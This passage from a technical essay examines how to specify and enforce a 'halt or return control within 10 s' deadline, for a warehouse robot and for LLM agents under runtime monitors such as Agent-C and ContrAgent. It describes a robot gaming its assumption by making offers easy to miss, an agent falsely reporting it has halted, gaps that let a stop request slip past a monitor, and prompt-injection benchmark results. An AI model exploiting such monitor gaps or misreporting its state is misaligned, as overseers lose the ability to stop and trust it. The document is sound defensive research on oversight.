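| Halt or return | G(brake → F_[0,4] halted) | G(request → F_[0,10](halted ∨ returned)) |

For the first guarantee, the robot must offer control within 1 s of the request and release it within 1 s of the supervisor's input. The supervisor's 8 s bring the total to 10 s. For the second, the robot must apply the brakes within 6 s unless it has already halted or the supervisor has taken control, and braking uses the other 4 s.

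The second assumption doesn't mention the supervisor at all. The robot can wait almost 6 s for someone to take over, and if nobody does, it meets the deadline by itself. This works as long as braking fits within T. If the brakes could need 11 s, even a robot that braked at once might be too late. (The minimum risk manoeuvre in UN Regulation No. 157 is a fallback of the same kind, although it has no upper time limit.)

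The assumption about the brakes is also easier to defend. An engineer can set a maximum load and test the brakes with it on the worst floor in the building, but nobody can set a maximum for how long a person takes to respond. The slowest driver in the simulator study described earlier took more than three times the 8 s assumed here.

Joining the two parts as "assumption → guarantee" leaves a loophole. If the supervisor misses a single offer on Monday, the assumption is false of the whole trace. The implication is then true even if the robot ignores every request on Tuesday. To close the loophole, we can attach the assumption to each request:

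G((request ∧ F_[0,9] input) → F_[0,10] returned)

Now a missed offer excuses the robot only for that request.

But the robot can still benefit from making the supervisor fail. If it displays its offer in small grey type, the supervisor will miss more offers, and each miss excuses the robot. The designer therefore needs separate requirements for the offer, such as how large and how loud it must be. The halt-or-return guarantee doesn't have this weakness, because the robot has to stop whether or not anyone saw the offer.

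Exact times also cause a technical problem in assumptions. A guarantee can include an exact time and stay within coFlat-MTL, as formula (e) showed. But using (e) as an assumption would take the whole implication outside coFlat-MTL, because a counterexample would have to be a run that satisfies (e) after every request while violating the guarantee.

### Computing the controller

*Synthesis* means computing a controller from the formula instead of checking a finished design. Bouyer and colleagues note that synthesis is undecidable for MITL in general unless we limit the controller's resources. Ničković's thesis includes a method, developed with Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli, for requirements of the form G φ in which φ refers only to a bounded time ahead. They argue that an unbounded "eventually" is often an abstraction of a requirement that has a deadline, so it makes sense to work with the deadline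 directly.

The first step is to calculate the horizon of φ, which is 10 s for the plain deadline. The second step moves the moment of evaluation to the end of that period, so that the formula refers only to the past. Let P_I φ mean that φ was true at some moment whose distance *before* now lies in I. The plain deadline becomes

G(P_[10,10] request → P_[0,10] halted)

or "if there was a request exactly 10 seconds ago, the robot has been halted at some moment since". The two versions are true on the same infinite traces. The advantage of the second is that an automaton can evaluate it from what has already happened. For the first, it would have to guess at the request whether a halt will follow, and abandon the guess later if it was wrong. A controller can't base its decisions on guesses of that kind.

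The third step builds the automaton, which must record when each atom changed during the last 10 s. Like many monitors, the method therefore needs bounded variability, a limit on how often an atom can change in a given time. If *request* can change at most four times in 10 s, which allows two presses of the button, a recorder with five states and four clocks can track it. Each clock measures the time since one change, and the recorder reuses the clocks once a press is too old to matter. A button that ignores further presses for a few seconds enforces the limit.

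The last step turns the automaton into a game between the controller and its environment. For the robot, the environment chooses when requests arrive and how long braking takes, up to 4 s, and the controller chooses when to brake. The controller loses if the robot hasn't halted within 10 s of a request. Working backwards from that loss shows that the controller has also lost if the brakes aren't on after 6 s, because the environment can then make braking take the full 4 s. Before then the controller can still win, so the solution is to brake within 6 s of the request. If braking could take 11 s, the controller would already have lost when the request arrived, so no controller could guarantee the deadline.

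The worked example in the thesis is an arbiter, a component that shares one resource among n clients. A client raises a request signal, the arbiter raises a grant signal, the client lowers its request when it has finished, and the arbiter withdraws the grant. The specification sets time bounds on granting the resource, on how long a client may keep it, and on withdrawing the grant. It has separate parts for the clients and the arbiter because the arbiter can't force a client to finish.

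The deadline an arbiter can guarantee depends on how long each client may keep the resource. Suppose three clients ask at the same moment and each may keep the resource for up to 4 s. Even an arbiter that reacts instantly may have to keep the third client waiting for 8 s, so no arbiter can guarantee every grant within 7 s. If the clients had no time limit, the arbiter couldn't guarantee the second client any deadline. The clients' 4 s bound plays the same part as the supervisor's 8 s bound did in the handback.

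Maler, Ničković and Pnueli ran their first experiments in discrete time, which makes the automaton finite and suits models with many states. But large time constants make the automaton grow. With one-millisecond ticks, it must count to 10,000 to track a 10-second deadline. Tools for continuous time handle long deadlines better but have to list the other states one by one.

### The model and the machine

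A proof can show that the robot's model never misses the deadline, but the real robot still might if worn tyres make it take 5 s to brake instead of the 4 s assumed in the model.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework that makes this dependence explicit. It has three components, and each has a counterpart in the robot example:

| Component | What it is | For the robot |
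|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects the world | The automaton for the robot, with its assumptions about the brakes and the supervisor |
| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | G(request → F_[0,10](halted ∨ returned)) |
| Verifier | A procedure that produces a checkable guarantee | The observer and the reachability search |

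They use "safety" in its everyday sense, which is broader than the safety properties of temporal logic. Their definition ties the guarantee to the world model, so the 4 s for braking and the 8 s for the supervisor belong in that model. Under the definition, the model must also cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, *over-approximate* it, by allowing everything that could really happen and perhaps more. If a robot needs between 2.5 s and 3.5 s to brake, a model that allows any braking time up to 4 s is an over-approximation, but a model that allows only 3 s isn't, because itleaves out times the robot could really take.

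People's behaviour can also change after the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around automated vehicles once they are used to them, which could invalidate a safety record built up over a million miles. They use the example to criticise safety claims based on testing, but it applies equally to proofs that assume how people will behave. A supervisor who has learned that the robot always stops by itself may respond more slowly than they did in the first week.

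Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that a verifier couldn't get accurate enough data about the starting conditions anyway. He writes that the resulting proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself". One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. The formal guarantee covered the internal design of its software, not the landing, and a short circuit could still have made the software fail.

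*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, answers this and other objections. It accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can support a proof even though it doesn't predict the exact temperature. The model also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. As a backup, a monitor compares the running system with the model and switches to a more cautious controller when they disagree.

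One design the reply describes suits the stop deadline well. An advanced controller runs the system while a simple baseline controller stands by. The verifier only has to prove that for the next few steps the baseline controller could still recover, not that the advanced controller is always safe. For the robot, the planner drives and the baseline controller brakes, so the verifier checks whether braking now would still meet the deadline. The watchdog described earlier makes the same check.

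For deadlines, I would call the reply convincing about the brakes but less so about the monitor.

Suppose the robot starts to brake at 6 s, but the floor is wet and it slows at half the expected rate. The monitor may notice at 7 s that the robot no longer matches the model, but by then the most cautious action is to keep braking. Slowing from 2 m/s at 0.25 m/s² instead of 0.5 m/s² takes 8 s, so the robot halts at 14 s, and a fallback helps only if the designer has left time for it.

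A human supervisor is harder to model than a brake. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The question was about AI systems that might exploit people, but it also applies to returning control to a person. For timing alone, an easy solution is to let the modeled supervisor do anything at any moment, or nothing at all. That model is sound, and "halt or return control within T" is provable in it. "A person takes control within 10 seconds" is not provable in it, because the supervisor may never act. Any narrower model that makes this claim provable could be wrong about the next supervisor.

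In the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of formal verification argued that we don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because we can design systems that are easy to verify. Another commenter, who favours code that comes with its own proofs, thought the proposals Dickson criticises were wildly unrealistic. Proving a stop deadline is much less ambitious than those proposals, and we can feasibly design the system to make the proof easier. If the wettest floor in the warehouse allows only 0.25 m/s², limiting the robot to 1 m/s restores the 4 s braking time but doubles the time for every trip it used to make at 2 m/s.

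## Can current monitors for language-model agents enforce such deadlines?

The software agent that maintains a company's servers chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody has a model of all its runs to check in advance. Operators can instead put a monitor between the agent and its tools to check each step against a temporal formula before the agent takes it. Several research groups have built monitors that enforce the order of actions well, but none of the systems described below can by itself make an agent halt within 10 seconds.

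### From tool calls to a verdict

A *tool call* is a structured message in which the language model names a program and gives its arguments, such as copy(table = "customers"). The monitor adds the proposed call to the trace, works out which atoms are true at the new position, and checks the formula. If the call would make the formula false no matter what happens next, the monitor blocks it before the tool runs.

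Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a monitor called Agent-C. Its trace is a list of tool calls, each with its arguments, its output and some facts about the state of the tools just before the call. Three constructs deal with order:

- *Before*: whenever the agent calls P, it must have called Q earlier.
- *After*: whenever the agent calls P, it must call Q later.
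- *Seq*: the run must contain a call to P followed by a call to Q.

Each construct can carry conditions on the arguments. In a customer-service example, the agent may look up an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into first-order logic. It then uses a constraint solver to check whether any continuation of the trace satisfies the rules, and discards the proposed call if the solver finds none. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and have the model generate another. With models that run on a provider's servers, it has to send the whole prompt again.

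*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which uses LTL on finite traces, with one position per agent action. Its atoms come from a fixed list of tests. For example, Call(T) is true when the agent calls tool T, and Num(T, f) ≤ c is true when the number in argument f of that call is at most c. Each rule is a *contract*, which pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee that the agent must meet.

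One contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after approval, ContrAgent blocks the call, removes it from the trace and sends the agent the reason. A contract can also redirect the call to a safer tool or refer it to a person.

Tool calls have a fixed format, but many rules concern ordinary text, such as "warmly greet the customer". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) handles these with a *labeler* that reads the agent's inputs and outputs and determines which atoms are true. Its monitor, TRAC, then checks an LTL formula by rewriting it after each step to cover only what remains to be satisfied. An extended version also estimates the risk of a future violation and can change the agent's inputs or replace its outputs to prevent one.

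TRAC separates labeling from temporal reasoning because language models are poor at judging temporal patterns directly. Their accuracy fell as the events moved further apart and as the number of rules and atoms grew. When TRAC handled the temporal reasoning, even small models that only did the labeling performed at least as well as the largest models judging alone.

### How well do they enforce order?

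Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. These are the retail results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model:

| Safeguard | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard (a language model as judge) | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec (rules with triggers) | 84.1% | 37.4% |
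| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Agent-C also scored 100% on policy with the other four models. Its design guarantees this if the formulas capture the policy, because it rejects every call they rule out. The effect on completed tasks is more informative, and it was positive in almost every comparison, although AgentSpec did slightly better with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks (38.7% against 35.8%).

They also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the user wants something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these tasks without a safeguard and in none with Agent-C.

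Xiao and colleagues ran ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven customer-service domains. The agent used the model gemini-2.5-flash:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

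With a weaker model, the prompted procedure blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell to 68%, since a monitor can't make the agent more capable. In the healthcare domain, ContrAgent lowered completion from 90% to 83% because the agent sometimes didn't retry after a blocked call.

The other three tests used recorded runs. On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. The replay stops at the first blocked call, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

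ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of the tasks in each domain on all four attempts, but it broke a policy rule at least once on each of those tasks. The rule it broke most often forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn.

Two of ContrAgent's three authors work for Sponsio Labs, and its implementation started from that company's software, so an independent test would be useful. Still, both groups' results are good evidence that temporal formulas can keep an agent's actions in the right order. None of these experiments tested a deadline in seconds.

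### Writing the stop deadline in each language

In Agent-C, the nearest we can get to the plain deadline is

After(stop(id = a), True, halted(id = b), a == b)

The identifier ties each halt to its own request. But *After* means only "later in the list", so a halt a week after the request satisfies the rule. Kamath and colleagues note that the language has no "next" operator, so we also can't limit the number of calls between the request and the halt.

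The trace also contains only tool calls, so it doesn't record a person pressing "stop". For user approvals, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that only records the approval in the trace. If stop requests were recorded the same way, a request wouldn't appear in the trace until the agent called the tool.

Could we carry the deadline as data, as Nikou and colleagues did for the traffic light? Agent-C can compare numbers, so we could write

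After(stop(due = d), True, halted(time = t), t <= d)

This does state a deadline, but Agent-C can't detect a miss when it happens. The solver only checks whether some continuation satisfies the rule, and it has no constraint that later calls have later times. At 40 s, it still allows for a future call with t = 5, so the rule fails only if the session ends without such a call. The agent also writes the value of t itself, as an argument, because *After* can't read the tool state at the later call.

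ContrAgent can express order with G(stop → F halted), and can count steps. G(stop → (halted ∨ X halted)) requires a halt by the agent's next action. For seconds, an appendix lists the quantity Since(a), the time since event a, which ContrAgent reads from recorded timestamps. With it we can write

G(stop → (Since(stop) ≤ 10 U (halted ∧ Since(stop) ≤ 10)))

This is a real deadline, but ContrAgent evaluates it only when an event occurs. Xiao and colleagues describe Since as an extension of the implementation, outside their formal model.

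We can write the first two ContrAgent formulas in TRAC, but not the third. A step can be as small as one sentence of the agent's output, so a limit of ten steps may mean ten sentences.

TemporalGuard checks conversations. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it as a past-time temporal logic that enforces constraints up to the moment of the check. With the operator S ("since"), a rule of this kind can forbid any action after an unreleased stop request:

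G(action → ¬(¬release S stop))

A past-time logic with time intervals could also express the deadline, as the previous section showed, but something would still have to trigger the check when the 10 seconds are up.

| System | Order | Number of steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Yes | No | No |
| ContrAgent | Yes | Yes, in agent actions | Only with Since, outside the formal model |
| TRAC | Yes | Yes, in inputs and outputs | No |
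| TemporalGuard | Yes, looking back | Not mentioned in *CaMeLoT* | Not mentioned in *CaMeLoT* |

### A stop request during a 40-second call

Suppose the agent has just started copying a database when someone presses "stop" at 0 s. The copy runs until 40 s. At 41 s the agent takes its next action, confirming that it has halted. With T = 10 s, it has missed the deadline by about half a minute.

By ContrAgent's definitions, the rules give these verdicts:

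| Rule | Verdict at 41 s |
|---|---|
| A halt comes later | Met |
| A halt comes by the next action | Met |
| A halt comes within 10 s of the button press | Violated |
| A halt comes within 10 s of the request reaching the agent at 40 s | Met |

The last two rows use the same formula and differ only in which event *stop* stands for. Many agents read new messages only between tool calls. If the software records the request when passing it to the model, a halt that took 41 s appears to have taken 1 s.

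The third rule does detect the miss, but 31 seconds too late. It also makes every action after the deadline a violation, so ContrAgent would block them all, including the confirmation of the halt and any call to shut down the agent's background jobs.

A monitor of this kind runs when the agent proposes an action or a tool returns a result. It can block a forbidden action, but it has nothing to block while the copy is running. The plain deadline is a safety property, and Xiao and colleagues build on the idea that a monitor can enforce such properties by stopping a run at the first action that violates the policy. But the robot and the agent miss their deadlines because time passes, not because of any action, and a monitor can't block the passage of time.

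ContrAgent handles required actions in two ways. Under a rule such as G(stop → X halt), it tells the agent to call the tool *halt* next and rejects anything else. This determines the agent's next action but not when the agent takes it. For a rule with an unbounded "eventually", ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and reports a failure if the agent never takes the action. Agent-C also checks for unfinished obligations when the agent tries to end the session. Neither end-of-session check runs if a tool call hangs.

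Checking a plan in advance avoids part of this problem. *CaMeLoT* extracts requirements from the user's prompt, writes them in temporal logic and verifies that the agent's plan satisfies them. If the whole plan is available, this check can reveal that a required step is missing. But the plan doesn't show how long the copy will take unless it includes reliable time limits for each step, and it can't show when someone will press "stop".

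### Adding a timer outside the agent

To enforce the deadline, we need a timer that runs separately from the agent, receives the stop request directly from the console, and can end a tool call that is already running. This is the watchdog described earlier for the robot. If ending the copy takes up to 2 s, the timer must act by 8 s:

| Time | Monitor | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Starts blocking new calls | Starts |
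| 8 s | Still blocking | Ends the copy |
| 10 s | Still blocking | Checks that the copy has stopped, and alerts a person if it hasn't |

The 8-second wait lets short calls finish. A copy known to need 40 s won't finish in that time, so the timer could act immediately.

ContrAgent can already do the monitor's part. It has a test, Ctx(k, w), that is true when a stored setting k has the value w. If the console changes the setting directly, one contract for each tool T is enough:

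G(Ctx(stop, on) → ¬Call(T))

We could also have the timer add an entry to the trace every second, like the heartbeats in the robot's log. The monitor could then report the missed deadline at the first entry after 10 s instead of at 41 s. ContrAgent would need changes, because only the agent's own actions add entries to its trace. The monitor would also still need a way to end the copy.

Some calls can't be cancelled, for example because a remote service is already carrying them out. In that case, the limit has to apply before the call starts. If the copying tool accepts a time limit as an argument, ContrAgent can require

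G(Call(copy) → Num(copy, timeout) ≤ 8)

If every tool has a similar rule, all running calls end within 8 s of a stop request, because each has at most 8 s left and the monitor allows no new ones. This works only if the tools stop within their time limits. A copy that takes 40 s must also be split into at least five parts, and the database must remain usable if the agent stops between two of them. "No tool calls in flight" is also only one of the conditions for a software agent to be *halted*.

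The monitor's speed matters too. ContrAgent's check took less than 1.4 milliseconds for 99% of calls in the slowest of its four benchmarks, which is negligible compared with the deadline. Agent-C allows its solver up to two minutes, twelve times the deadline, and doesn't accept the call if the solver finds no answer in that time. This default is safe for a new action, but a call that shuts something down would wait just as long. The timer's command to end a tool call should therefore go straight to the system that runs the tool, without passing through the agent or its monitor.

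### When the monitor gets the atoms wrong

The stop rules also depend on recognising the request and the halt correctly. ContrAgent avoids many errors by reading atoms from structured fields, such as the name of a tool or whether a call succeeded. Xiao and colleagues used 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench to test how much the remaining errors mattered. ContrAgent detected 75.1% of these runs. Detection rose only to 75.4% when the researchers corrected the value of the most influential atom, which records whether the forbidden action succeeded.

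They conclude that the other quarter of the runs broke rules that no contract covered. Detection was lowest for gemini-2.5-flash, at 54.7%, although ContrAgent had kept the same model from 98% of forbidden tasks in the live test. The two tests measure different things, but the gap is large enough that the 98% shouldn't be taken as a general detection rate.

Stop requests in free text are harder to detect. Xiao and colleagues report that the unsafe records ContrAgent missed on R-Judge, 13% of the total, depended on meaning rather than procedure. A text pattern for stop requests would have the same difficulty. A pattern that matches the word "stop" misses "hold on a minute" and is wrongly triggered by "don't stop until the copy is finished". The deadline formula is vacuously satisfied when a request is missed, and a false detection halts the agent for no reason. A labeler that takes meaning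 into account should make fewer of these mistakes but can still make some. If the user instead presses a button that sends a fixed signal, the monitor doesn't have to interpret the request.

For *halted*, a text pattern is worse still, since an agent can write "I have stopped" while a job it started is still running.

Someone also has to write the rules, and a language model can draft them. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the results matched those of the hand-written rules exactly, although the translation contained some unnecessary checks. ContrAgent also uses a language model to draft its formulas, then translates each one back into English for a person to review. For a stop rule, the reviewer should check that the English version gives a number of seconds and the event that starts the count.
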